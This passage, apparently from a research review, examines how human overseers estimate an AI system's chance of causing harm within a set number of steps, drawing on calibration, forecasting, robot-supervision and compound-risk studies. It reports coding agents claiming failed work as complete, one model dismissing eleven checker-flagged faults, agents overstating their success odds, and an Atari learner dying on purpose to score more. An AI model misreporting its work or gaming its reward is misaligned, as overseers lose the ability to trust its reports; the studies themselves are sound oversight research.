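| Trained, in teams | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because many of their original scores were close to zero. Their median increases were smaller, at 10.2%, 54.7% and 141.7%. But even people without training were less accurate when they could express only two or three levels of probability.

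The results are less encouraging for low probabilities. Friedman and colleagues separately tested forecasts between 0% and 14% by rounding them all to about 7%. Rounding worsened the superforecasters' scores by 85.8% on average and by 32.2% on the median question. For all forecasters together, it worsened the average score by 3.4% but improved the score on the median question by 0.5%. So on a typical question, most people's distinctions between, say, 3% and 12% added no accuracy. A 10% threshold falls within this range, so an ordinary overseer might separate likely dangers from unlikely ones and still be unreliable near the threshold.

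### Overconfidence and the hard-easy effect

In a typical laboratory calibration experiment, people choose between two answers to a general-knowledge question and give a probability, from 50% to 100%, that their choice is right. They are usually overconfident. According to *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, people who say 90% on moderately difficult questions are typically right only 75% of the time. Lichtenstein and colleagues found overconfidence in most of the tasks they reviewed, among participants from widely different backgrounds.

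People tend to be most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which is called the hard-easy effect. It appears in an experiment that the psychologist Stuart Oskamp published in 1962. Undergraduates, trainee psychologists and experienced clinical psychologists read the results of 200 personality tests and judged whether each patient was in hospital for psychiatric or purely medical reasons. The undergraduates were 78% confident on average and right 70% of the time. On the easiest cases, all three groups were underconfident, with 83% confidence and 87% accuracy.

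Oskamp then trained the undergraduates in two groups. One group learned simple rules for telling the patients apart, and its accuracy rose from 67% to 73% while its confidence stayed at 78%. The other group saw its calibration results after every 50 cases, and its confidence fell from 78% to 74% while its accuracy stayed at 68%. Both kinds of training brought confidence closer to accuracy, but only the rules improved accuracy. For an overseer, learning how a system fails may be at least as useful as learning to be less confident.

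Feedback also helped in an experiment by Joe and Pauline Adams. Fourteen people judged the relationship between pairs of words and saw their calibration results after each of five sessions. Their calibration error fell by 48% on average, while that of six people without this feedback rose by 36%. However, Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded in the 1981 edition of their review that training improves calibration only to a limited extent, according to the summary quoted in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023).

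Some of the overconfidence may come from the way researchers choose their questions. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn about deceptive ones, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. Foods often come from the countries people associate them with, but here the association leads to the wrong answer. A test with many such questions will make people look overconfident even if their confidence would be justified on an ordinary sample. Gigerenzer and colleagues' theory specifies when overconfidence and the hard-easy effect should appear, disappear or reverse.

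Chance can also produce a hard-easy effect. Suppose someone takes many tests of 20 questions, has a 75% chance of getting each question right and always says "75%", so she is perfectly calibrated. By luck, she will get 12 or fewer right on about one test in ten, and 18 or more right on about one in eleven. If a researcher calls the low-scoring tests hard and the high-scoring tests easy, she will seem overconfident on the hard tests and underconfident on the easy ones, by at least 15 percentage points in each case. Deciding which questions are hard before seeing the answers avoids this problem. But this kind of luck cannot explain why people are overconfident on average over all the questions.

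The choice of questions matters for overseers too. The signs of danger an overseer has learned should be about as useful as before if engineers send her a random sample of states, but may mislead her more often if they send only the states that an automatic monitor could not classify. Hard questions need not lead to serious overconfidence, though. IARPA deliberately chose difficult ones, and the forecasters were overconfident by only about 2 points. Moore and colleagues cite a review of laboratory research that estimated overconfidence at 9 points.

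### Physicians' estimates

Physicians judge probabilities as part of their work, but much of the evidence suggests they are poorly calibrated. AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says* describes research in which physicians and nurse practitioners read about patients and estimated their chance of having a disease. Attending physicians, the most senior group, put the chance of pneumonia at 95% after a positive X-ray (the scientific literature supported 46% to 65%) and at 50% after a negative one (the correct range was 10% to 19%). They put the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram at 50% (the correct range was 3% to 9%).

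Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (2009), in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, found that physicians at an outpatient clinic also overestimated the probability that their patients had pneumonia. But the physicians recognised which symptoms were more informative and seemed to use base rates correctly. Their problem was partly poor calibration, which is easier to correct than an inability to distinguish patients who are more likely to have pneumonia from those who are less likely. If an AI system regularly fails in only 20% of the cases where an overseer says "40%", engineers can adjust her estimates before comparing them with α.

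Low estimates can be more accurate than high ones. In one group of 2,071 children, physicians estimated the chance of pneumonia before seeing an X-ray. Of the children given estimates below 5%, 4.3% had definite pneumonia, compared with only 30.6% of those given estimates above 75%. Counting probable cases as well raises these figures to 10.0% and 52.8%, which puts the low-risk group above 5%. As with traces of rain in Hartford, how accurate the estimates appear depends on how the event is defined.

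Such errors affect decisions. Ebell and colleagues found that physicians tended to overestimate the chance of pneumonia in patients with an acute cough, and that giving them a probability from a clinical decision rule changed about one in six of their decisions. The physicians' threshold for ordering a test was 9.5%, close to the α of 10% in many of the examples above.

A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but a physician may never learn what happened to a patient she sent home. She also has reason to worry more about missing pneumonia than about treating a healthy patient. An overseer who stops an agent whenever she sees danger is in a similar position, because she will not learn which of those runs would have ended well.

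### Forecasts about artificial intelligence

The Forecasting Research Institute tested people's forecasts about AI in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts between June and October 2022. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 short-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

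Both groups underestimated progress on three tests of language models. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results that the models achieved:

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

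In all three rows, progress was faster than either the superforecasters or the experts expected. The superforecasters had excellent records on political questions, but their errors here were large, and larger than the experts'. No single row proves that the forecasters were badly calibrated, and the three are not independent tests, because all the results depended on how fast language models improved.

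A newer Forecasting Research Institute project, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. *Wave 2* (2025) covers the survey of 277 experts and 58 superforecasters in August and September 2025, which included a question about the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. According to Bazir's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, the experts gave a 20% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040.

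The panel's members disagree widely. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median forecasts for 2030 on a difficult programming test were low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected models to solve at least 60% of the problems. In 2026 the institute repeated a question for the first time, asking again about AI's impact on society by 2040. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the institute also asked for forecasts of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. These task-length forecasts will test calibration better because their outcomes will be known much sooner.

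All these forecasts concern the progress of a whole field over several years, not the next k steps of one system. An overseer who underestimates progress in AI might expect an agent to fail at tasks it can now do safely, or might think it incapable of a harmful action it can now carry out.

AI models might eventually help with the forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best models are now about as accurate as the median superforecaster on a varied set of questions. However, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, found that models were close to chance at predicting whether particular scientific advances would happen.

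### How the overseer's task compares

The well-calibrated forecasters judged many cases, received quick and clear feedback, could find out how often similar events had happened, and forecast events that were not very rare. Mellers and colleagues note that expert bridge players and racetrack bettors, who are also well calibrated, get repeated and unambiguous feedback too. None of these conditions has been shown to be enough on its own, but together they suggest where an overseer is likely to judge probabilities well.

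An overseer can judge dozens of states from a single run of a software agent, but those states often lead to the same outcome. Suppose she estimates the probability of failure within 20 steps, and the agent deletes a database at step 50. Her estimates for steps 31 to 49 are all scored against that one failure, so she learns about one failure rather than 19. She would learn more from a random sample of states from many runs.

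Overseers could get feedback faster than weather forecasters do, because an agent may take 20 steps within minutes. But some harms, such as a leak of private data, may go unnoticed for months, and overseers get no feedback on runs they stop. Rerunning the agent in a sandbox could provide the missing feedback in both cases, if the sandbox can record the harm. The person who labelled failed runs for Shen and colleagues had no such feedback, so that study provides little evidence about how well a trained overseer could do.

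Base rates are harder to obtain for AI systems. The forecasters who began at 20% for a deadly confrontation at sea could count earlier ones, and meteorologists have long climate records, but an overseer of a new system has no comparable history. Even a long record may describe a policy that is no longer in use if the developer has changed the system. Recorded runs of the current version, like those Wang and colleagues used for their monitor, would give the overseer a starting point to adjust for the details of the state.

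The greatest difficulty is that serious failures are rare, so overseers get little feedback. Suppose an overseer gives each of 1,000 unrelated states a 1% chance of leading to danger. If she is right, about 10 will do so, and the number will usually be between 4 and 17. If the true chance is 2%, the number will still be in that range about 30% of the time. She could therefore easily miss her error even after 1,000 judgements. If she had labelled each state by whether its chance of danger was above 1.5%, every label would be wrong.

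An overseer could practise on more common failures instead of rare ones, if the skill carries over. Adams and Adams found some evidence that calibration can carry over between tasks. For four days, eight people received feedback on their calibration as they estimated proportions of coloured dots, judged whether statements were true and compared weights blindfolded. On the fifth day, they were better calibrated on a new task with pairs of words than eight others who had received no feedback. But all of these tasks were about present facts, and none involved rare events, so the experiment doesn't show whether practice on common failures would help an overseer judge a 1% risk.

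## Predicting what the system itself will do

Unlike a rain forecaster, who has to predict only the weather, an overseer has to predict both what an AI system will do and how its surroundings will respond. This is because the system's policy affects whether it fails within the set number of steps. Predicting the system's behavior is much harder for a software agent with hundreds of possible next commands than for a robot that is about to hit a wall.

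### Physical systems over a few seconds

Prediction is probably easiest for a physical system over a few seconds, because the laws of motion allow few outcomes in that time. Drivers make such predictions all the time. In a hazard-prediction test, a driver watches a film of a road, which is cut off just before a hazard develops, and then says what will happen next. A related measure, time to collision, is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 40 metres behind a stationary lorry, has two seconds. If the lorry is moving in the same direction at 10 metres per second, the car has four.

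This calculation assumes that neither vehicle changes speed, so it does not show whether they will collide. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so it will hit the stationary lorry unless it starts to brake within 0.75 seconds. Someone who judges the distance and speed perfectly still has to predict when the car will brake, which depends on its policy.

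Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, made this part of the task much easier. They studied programs learning to play Atari games by trial and error. For the first four and a half hours of training, an overseer watched a slowed-down game, saw each action the program proposed, and replaced any catastrophic one with a safe one. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over from the overseer.

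| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Catastrophes under the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The program shoots its own barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The program loses a life on Level 1 | 0.0001 per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

Two of the researchers served as overseers. They saw each action before it took effect, so they did not have to guess what the program would do next. Saunders and colleagues had also chosen only catastrophes that the program could avoid by changing course at the last moment. But in Pong, the critical error often comes hundreds of frames before the point is lost, so an overseer would need to know how the program plays to prevent the loss.

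Some labels were wrong even in this task. An early Blocker for Road Runner failed after 16 million frames, when the program found a new way to die in the top right corner of the screen. Dying at the right moment let it repeat Level 1 and earn more points. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames, then retrained the Blocker. The death rate then fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

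Later work on robots has mostly left people to decide when to step in, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026). The paper's method gives that decision to a program that learns alongside the robot, though people can still take over as a fallback.

### A supervisor's safe set

*Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee and colleagues, 2018) models how a person decides that a robot is in danger. It builds on cognitive science research suggesting that people predict how a physical scene will unfold by running a noisy mental simulation. If a supervisor's simulation is wrong about how the robot moves, she will step in at the wrong moments.

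The model begins with what the robot can actually do. For each state x, which includes the robot's position and heading, engineers can compute V(x) from the robot's equations of motion. If they measure safety by distance from the obstacle, V(x) is the smallest distance the robot will reach when it steers as well as possible against the worst possible outside disturbance. Where V(x) is negative, the robot may hit the obstacle however well it steers. The other states form the safe set.

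The supervisor has her own idea of the robot's motion, which leads to her own value, V_S(x). She also wants a safety margin, μ. She intervenes when

V_S(x) ≤ μ + w

where w is random noise, drawn afresh for each judgement. Her internal safe set consists of the states where V_S(x) is at least μ. The model assumes that she errs only towards caution, so this set never includes a state outside the true safe set.

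An observer sees only where she intervenes, and has to work out both the margin and her idea of the motion from that. McPherson and colleagues take a candidate for her idea, such as a robot that turns more slowly than the real one, and compute its value at each of the n points where she intervened. For that candidate, the best estimate of the margin is the average of the values:

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ V(xⱼ)

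The researchers use the variance of the values to estimate the noise. They repeat this for every candidate in a library and keep the one that makes the observed interventions most likely. Because the model assumes normally distributed noise, this is the candidate whose values vary least.

Suppose a supervisor intervenes at three points. The values at those points would be 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 if the robot turned slowly, and they are 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8 at its true turning speed. Both speeds give a margin of 1.0, but only the slow speed explains why she chose those three points, because the values are then nearly equal. The method's estimate is therefore that she thinks the robot turns slowly.

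Twelve people took part in the user study, and the main analysis covers 11 of them. Each first steered a simulated robot for one minute to learn how it moved. They then watched robots drive towards obstacles and chose when to intervene. The researchers used the resulting 440 interventions to estimate each person's safe set. In the last phase, participants supervised teams of robots crossing a screen with ten obstacles. A robot detected and avoided an obstacle 80% of the time. Otherwise it drove on, and the supervisor had to remove the obstacle before the robot hit it. The screen didn't show whether a robot had detected an obstacle, so the supervisor had to infer this from how the robot moved.

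The robot teams differed in when they began to turn away from an obstacle they had detected. The standard team turned at the edge of the true safe set, and the learned team turned at the edge of the supervisor's own estimated safe set. The conservative team behaved as if every obstacle were twice its real size. An intervention was unnecessary if the robots nearby had already detected the obstacle and would have avoided it.

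| Team | Needless interventions per trial | Relative to standard | Relative to standard, as the model predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.54 | 100% | 100% |
| Learned | 7.31 | 58.3% | 55.4% |
| Conservative | 4.68 | 37.3% | 29% |

The learned team caused significantly fewer needless interventions than the standard team (p = 0.0328), and the model predicted the size of the reduction well. However, the conservative team did at least as well without any information about the supervisor. The conservative and learned teams did not differ significantly, so the study does not show that fitting the robots to each person is better than giving every obstacle more room. People also did not report significantly more trust in the learned team than in the standard one.

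The results matter for labels because people stepped in early. In the second phase, 397 of the 440 interventions (90%) came while the robot could still have avoided the obstacle. A supervisor might step in this early because she thinks the robot turns more slowly than it does, or because she knows exactly how it turns and wants more room, and the intervention looks the same in both cases.

An overseer's label has the same ambiguity, since it depends on both how likely she thinks danger is and how cautious she wants to be. One overseer may think a state has a 15% chance of danger and apply the threshold of α = 10% as instructed. Another may put the chance at 4% but reject anything above 3%, perhaps because she would take the blame for an accident. Both label the state dangerous, and a program such as Learn-pCTL takes both labels to mean that the probability is at least 10%. If the label is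 wrong, the first overseer needs to learn more about the system, but the second only needs to apply the threshold she was given.

McPherson and colleagues can separate belief from caution only because they have many interventions from each person and assume that people's ideas of the robot differ only in how fast it can turn. If a supervisor were wrong about how far the robot can see, the method would still describe her in terms of turning speed and margin. A software agent has no equations of motion from which to build a library of candidates.

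A more direct approach is to ask people what the system will do next. In the user study of *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), people learned the policies of two robots in small grid worlds and then predicted the robots' actions in environments they had not seen. One robot delivered packages and avoided mud, and the other could ride a skateboard to save effort. A test like this measures how well people know a policy, and their score does not depend on how cautious they want to be.

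### Expecting a language model to succeed or fail

People have much less experience with language models than with moving objects, so they have to generalise from whatever they have seen a model do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such generalisations. A participant estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

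For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. When they did, a small language model could learn to predict the changes. Vafa and colleagues used this model to stand in for human expectations and compared its predictions with the actual answers of eight language models. They scored the match from 0 to 1, penalizing unexpected errors more heavily when they assumed a more cautious user. For a user who relies on a model whenever she thinks it is more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 matched expectations best, with a score of 0.569. For a user who requires 99%, GPT-4 had the lowest score of the eight, 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca had the highest, 0.392.

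Requiring a 99% chance of success is the same as setting a failure threshold of α = 1%. The ranking at that level matters little today, because the scores were close together and the models are several generations old. The reason for the ranking may matter more. People generalise from a capable model's many good answers and expect it to succeed where it fails. Llama-2 70B, for example, correctly tracked which positions the players in a football match had swapped into, then failed on an almost identical question.

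According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expect an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. This expectation may be part of the problem. It is often reasonable for humans, since someone who can do calculus can usually add.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) examined whether models fail where people expect them to. The researchers tested 32 models, released between 2020 and 2023, on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting data. They based each question's difficulty rating on volunteers' expectations. The models failed more often on questions that people considered hard, so human expectations had some predictive value. But the models also failed on questions that people considered easy, and GPT-4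 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty.

A second group of volunteers checked the models' answers. They rarely accepted a wrong answer as right on easy additions and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check, but this was true of few other kinds of question. An overseer who relaxes when a task looks easy would therefore have missed many of these models' errors. Current models make far fewer mistakes on such questions, but the remaining mistakes may still occur where people don't expect them.

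An overseer also has to predict choices that are neither right nor wrong, such as whether an agent will ask for permission. People seem to expect an AI to choose as a human would. In the laboratory experiment in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people's predictions of an AI's choices were closer to human choices than to the AI's actual choices. They also tended to predict what they would have chosen themselves. An overseer who would never delete a folder without a backup may therefore underestimate the chance that the agent will.

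In one study, a model's explanations made people more confident in predicting its answers, but not clearly more accurate. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then asked them to predict its answer to a related question. They were right 61.4% of the time, or 63.4% when they also saw the model's explanation of its first answer. Guessing would give 50%. With 700 predictions in each condition, chance alone could easily produce a difference of two points. People's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale when they saw the explanation.

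Their accuracy depended heavily on how the second question differed from the first. They predicted 82% of answers correctly when only a word of quantity changed, such as "all birds" to "some birds", but 36%, which is worse than guessing, when the second question altered an assumption behind the first. Hong and Roth found that the explanations often did not address the altered condition, so people had nothing to reason from. An overseer who has watched an agent in one setting faces a similar problem when the setting changes.

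Newer models' explanations have not clearly done better, although the observers in this evidence were other language models. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), five observer models predicted how two Qwen models would respond to altered inputs. The Qwen models' explanations did not improve the predictions before further training. After training intended to improve them, the explanations helped the weaker observers but misled the stronger ones with confident, specific statements that were often wrong.

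In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out that a model's average of 79.8% on a mathematics benchmark does little to predict whether it will solve a particular problem, even if that problem is known to be very easy or very hard. They rated tasks on 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning and specialist knowledge, and trained programs to predict success from the ratings. These programs predicted individual results better than programs that used the text of the question, especially on unfamiliar tasks. Overseers might also predict better if they considered what a task requires before judging whether the system can do it.

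### Signs of failure in an agent's run

An overseer can also look at an agent's run so far, but the agent's own opinion of its chances is a poor guide. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded only 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Reviewing the finished work did not help the agents tell successes from failures, and the estimates they made before starting tended to distinguish the two slightly better. Asking the agents to look for bugs produced the best-calibrated estimates.

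Reports of finished work are no more reliable. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), agents had to build on their own code over a series of steps. In 52% of the steps they failed, they reported the step as complete and mentioned no failed check or missing requirement. Many of these runs contained evidence of the defect. In one, Claude Fable 5.1 ran a checking program that flagged 11 faulty pieces of code, then decided they were acceptable. An overseer who read the checker's output would have had better information than one who read the agent's summary.

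Other signs predict failure in one comparison and success in another. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examined whether long runs are more likely to fail, using data in which every coding agent had attempted every task. The direction of the relationship reversed depending on whether the analysis held the agent or the difficulty of the task constant. An overseer who learns how run length relates to failure by watching one agent do many tasks would therefore be wrong to apply that lesson when comparing several agents on the same task. The study also found that every agent failed some tasks that needed only a simple code change, because finding the right change required understanding the whole program.

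Overseers can also seem good at predicting failure when they only know which tasks are hard. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) makes this argument about automatic predictors, and it applies equally to people. The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk than a randomly chosen success, with ties counted as half. Suppose an agent fails in 8 of 10 runs on a hard task and 1 of 10 on an easy one. An overseer who predicts an 80% risk for every run of the hard task and 10% for every run of the easy task has an AUROC of 0.85 across all 20 runs, but 0.5 within each task, the same as guessing.

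This overseer is perfectly calibrated, and her labels for the start of each run would be correct. But she would give the same label to every later state, even though the chance of success can fall sharply in a single step, as it did in the Matplotlib run that Shen and colleagues studied. Researchers should compare her estimates for different runs of the same task to find out whether she can judge the state of a run and not only the task.

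People may at least know when they cannot predict something. In *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), scientists tried to predict the results of recent laboratory experiments and were right only about 20% of the time. They also rated how predictable each result was without doing the experiment. Their accuracy rose from about 5% for the results they rated least predictable to about 80% for the most predictable. These scientists had years of training in how such experiments behave. It is unclear whether an overseer could judge the predictability of an unfamiliar AI system as well, and the studies of how people generalise about language models give some reason for doubt.

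### When the policy is unknown

An overseer who cannot predict what the system will do might instead judge the worst or the best it could do. Either can differ from what the system will do.

Suppose a software agent is running out of disk space. It can move old files to an archive, which has a 2% chance of destroying data that somebody needs within the horizon, or delete them, which has a 40% chance. If it deletes with probability q, the chance of danger is

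(1 − q) × 2% + q × 40% = 2% + 38% × q

The worst policy always deletes and the best always archives. With a threshold of α = 10%, the state is dangerous if the overseer judges the worst case and safe if she judges the best. For the system's actual policy, the answer depends on q:

| Chance that the agent deletes, q | Chance of danger | Label at α = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (best case) | 2.0% | safe |
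| 10% | 5.8% | safe |
| 20% | 9.6% | safe |
| 25% | 11.5% | dangerous |
| 50% | 21.0% | dangerous |
| 100% (worst case) | 40.0% | dangerous |

The label changes when q reaches about 21%, so the overseer only needs to know whether q is above or below that value. Rens and colleagues and PRISM use different conventions for unknown policies, and these give opposite answers here too.

She might instead average over her uncertainty. If she thinks it equally likely that the agent never deletes and that it deletes half the time, her estimate is 11.5%, and she labels the state dangerous. That is sensible given what she knows, but reruns of the agent would show a rate of either about 2% or about 21%. If the rate were 2%, her label would count as wrong.

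Labeling states by their worst or best possible outcome is often useless for a general-purpose agent. An agent that can run any command can almost always do serious damage within a few steps, and it can almost always do nothing, so nearly every state is dangerous in the worst case and safe in the best. A program trained on these labels learns what the agent can do but almost nothing about what it is likely to do.

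McPherson and colleagues' safe set contains the states from which a robot that steers as well as possible can avoid a crash, even under the worst disturbance from outside. It doesn't measure how likely the robot is to crash under its actual policy. A robot that fails to detect one obstacle in five can be heading for an obstacle, well inside the true safe set, and still have a 20% chance of crashing if nobody helps. At α = 10%, the correct label for its actual policy is therefore "dangerous".

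### A new version of the system

An overseer's experience with a system becomes less useful when the developer replaces the model behind it. The new model may archive what the old one would have deleted. It is also unlikely to improve equally on all tasks, as the comparison of GPT-4 with its predecessor showed, so the overseer cannot lower all her estimates of the probability of failure by the same amount.

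People are slow to adjust their estimates of an AI's accuracy. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures. The AI's accuracy was fixed for each task. People carried their beliefs over, so someone who rated the AI 10 points higher at the end of one task expected its accuracy to be 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Within a task, people changed their estimates in the right direction, but only by about half as much as the evidence justified.

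An overseer who updates only half as far as the evidence warrants can give a state the wrong label. Suppose she expects a new version to fail in 5% of runs from a certain kind of state, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen one failure in 20 runs. She then watches 20 runs of the new version, and 4 fail. Combining the two gives 5 failures in 40 runs, or 12.5%, which is above a 10% threshold for labeling these states unsafe. If she moves her estimate only half as far, she arrives at 8.75% and continues to label them safe.

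Biswas and colleagues changed the task rather than the model, so we are inferring that overseers would carry over beliefs between model versions in the same way. Announcing a new version could instead make people expect too much change. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), 162 people worked with GPT and Claude models that were sometimes presented under another model's name, release year and capability scores. The study concluded that people's evaluations reflected the expectations set by these descriptions more than the models' performance. An overseer who hears that a version is safer may therefore lower her estimate of its chance of failure before she has seen it do anything.

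The policy can also change without warning if the system keeps learning while in use. After the program in Saunders and colleagues' study had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and 30%, because continued training made it forget what it had learned. An overseer who had watched it play safely for an hour could have been badly wrong about the next hour.

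If the new version is safer, the overseer will also take longer to learn how it fails. In the Pong experiment, the overseer needed about 0.8 seconds to judge each observation, and one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, so she could see 120 catastrophes in just over four hours. Once the program had learned to avoid them, the rate fell to about one in 100,000. At that rate, she would have to watch continuously for 110 days to see the same number.

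## Adding up risk over many steps

An overseer who knows exactly how likely an agent is to fail at its next step still has to work out how likely it is to fail within k steps. Few people do this correctly, even when an experimenter gives them the risk of each step. Some answer as though many steps were no riskier than one, and others add the risks together.

### The rule and two shortcuts

For an agent with a constant per-step risk p, like the one with a risk of 1% in the first worked example, the bounded-horizon probability is

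1 − (1 − p)^k

People who don't use this rule tend to average the risks or add them. For twenty steps with a 1% risk each, averaging gives 1% and adding gives 20%, while the correct answer is 18.2%. Adding gives a slightly high answer because fewer runs are left to fail at each step. Of 1,000 runs, about 10 fail at the first step but only about 8 at the twentieth.

A shortcut produces the wrong label whenever the threshold α lies between the shortcut's answer and the correct one. For a per-step risk of 1%:

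| Horizon k | Correct | Adding | Averaging gives the wrong label for α | Adding gives the wrong label for α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 5% | above 1%, up to 4.9% | above 4.9%, up to 5% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 20% | above 1%, up to 18.2% | above 18.2%, up to 20% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 50% | above 1%, up to 39.5% | above 39.5%, up to 50% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 100% | above 1%, up to 63.4% | above 63.4%, up to 100% |

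With α = 10%, the label should change from "safe" to "dangerous" at step 11. An overseer who adds the per-step risks changes it at step 10, so she mislabels only that horizon. An overseer who averages them never changes it, so she mislabels every horizon of 11 steps or more.

Averaging is the more harmful error because it makes dangerous states look safe. Adding wastes time by making some safe states look dangerous, but it doesn't cause the overseer to miss dangerous ones. An overseer who adds would also find it hard to discover her mistake, because she would need about 1,800 reruns just to reduce the margin of error to the difference between a failure rate of 18.2% and one of 20%.

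### Marbles, contraceptives and natural hazards

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, offered people a choice between bets. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe three of them:

| Bet | Share of red marbles in the bag | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a red marble seven times in a row | 90% | 48% |
| Draw a red marble once | 50% | 50% |
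| Draw a red marble at least once in seven tries | 10% | 52% |

Players put each marble back before drawing again. Most people preferred seven reds in a row to the single draw, and they preferred the single draw to at least one red in seven draws. In both comparisons they chose the less likely event.

Tversky and Kahneman explain this by anchoring, which means starting from a number at hand and adjusting it too little. People start from 90% and don't come down far enough, or start from 10% and don't go up far enough. In another example, high-school students had five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8. The median estimate was 512 for students who saw the numbers in this order and 2,250 for those who saw them in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and then guessed the rest.

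Asking whether an agent will fail at any of k steps is like the third bet, and asking whether it will stay safe at every step is like the first. Bar-Hillel's results suggest that an overseer would underestimate the risk with either question. The bets show the direction of this error but not its size, because somebody who put the chance of at least one red marble at 49% would have made the same choice as somebody who put it at 10%. The choices also suggest that most of these people were not adding the chances, because seven times 10% is 70%, which would have made the third bet look the best.

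Later researchers asked for the probabilities themselves. In *The Psychology of Contraceptive Surprises*, Shaklee and Fischhoff (1990) asked participants about the chance of avoiding pregnancy over longer and longer periods with different contraceptives. According to *Understanding cumulative risk* (McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird, 2009), only half of the participants realised that this chance keeps falling, while the others thought it stayed the same, rose, or went up and down. Even those who knew that it fell often thought it fell more slowly than it does, and they missed how a small difference in short-term risk grows over time. McCloy and colleagues give the example of two drugs with a 1% and a 3% risk of a side effect each year. Over ten years, the risks are 9.6% and 26%. Two agents with the same risks per step would therefore get different labels at a horizon of 10 steps and a threshold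 of 10%.

In 1997 Doyle asked about natural hazards as well as contraception. In one of the scenarios that McCloy and colleagues quote, a house has a 0.5% chance of being hit in any year, and participants estimated its chance of being hit, or of escaping, over periods from one month to 50 years. Many didn't see that time matters:

| Topic | Did not see that the chance of avoiding the event keeps falling | Did not see that the chance of at least one event keeps rising |
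|---|---|---|
| Contraception | 50% | 28% |
| Natural hazards | 25% | 16% |

Most of those who did not recognize that the chance of avoiding the event falls over longer periods either repeated the one-year figure for every period or thought the chance would rise. Averaging the yearly chances gives the one-year figure for every period when each year carries the same risk.

Most of the people who got the direction right calculated an answer, but with the wrong method. When the question was about at least one event, the most common method was to multiply the yearly risk by the number of years, and nobody used the correct rule. When the question was about avoiding the event, two people used it. For the house, multiplying works fairly well, giving 25% over 50 years when the correct answer is 22.2%. But with a risk of 5% a year, it gives 125% over 25 years, when the correct answer is 72.3%. Some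 of Doyle's participants wrote down probabilities above 100%, while others abandoned multiplication when it gave them such a result.

### A four-step production line

A person might average the chances at first and learn to do better. Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015), in *Is there something special with probabilities?*, tested this with a four-step whisky production line. In the version closest to an overseer's question, students saw the chance of an error at each step and estimated the chance of at least one error in the finished product. In the other version, they saw the chance that each step would go right and estimated the chance that all four would. The researchers told everyone that the steps were independent, meaning that an error at one does not affect the chance of an error at another.

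With error chances of 5%, 2%, 0% and 1%, for example, the answer is 7.8%. Adding gives 8% and averaging gives 2%.

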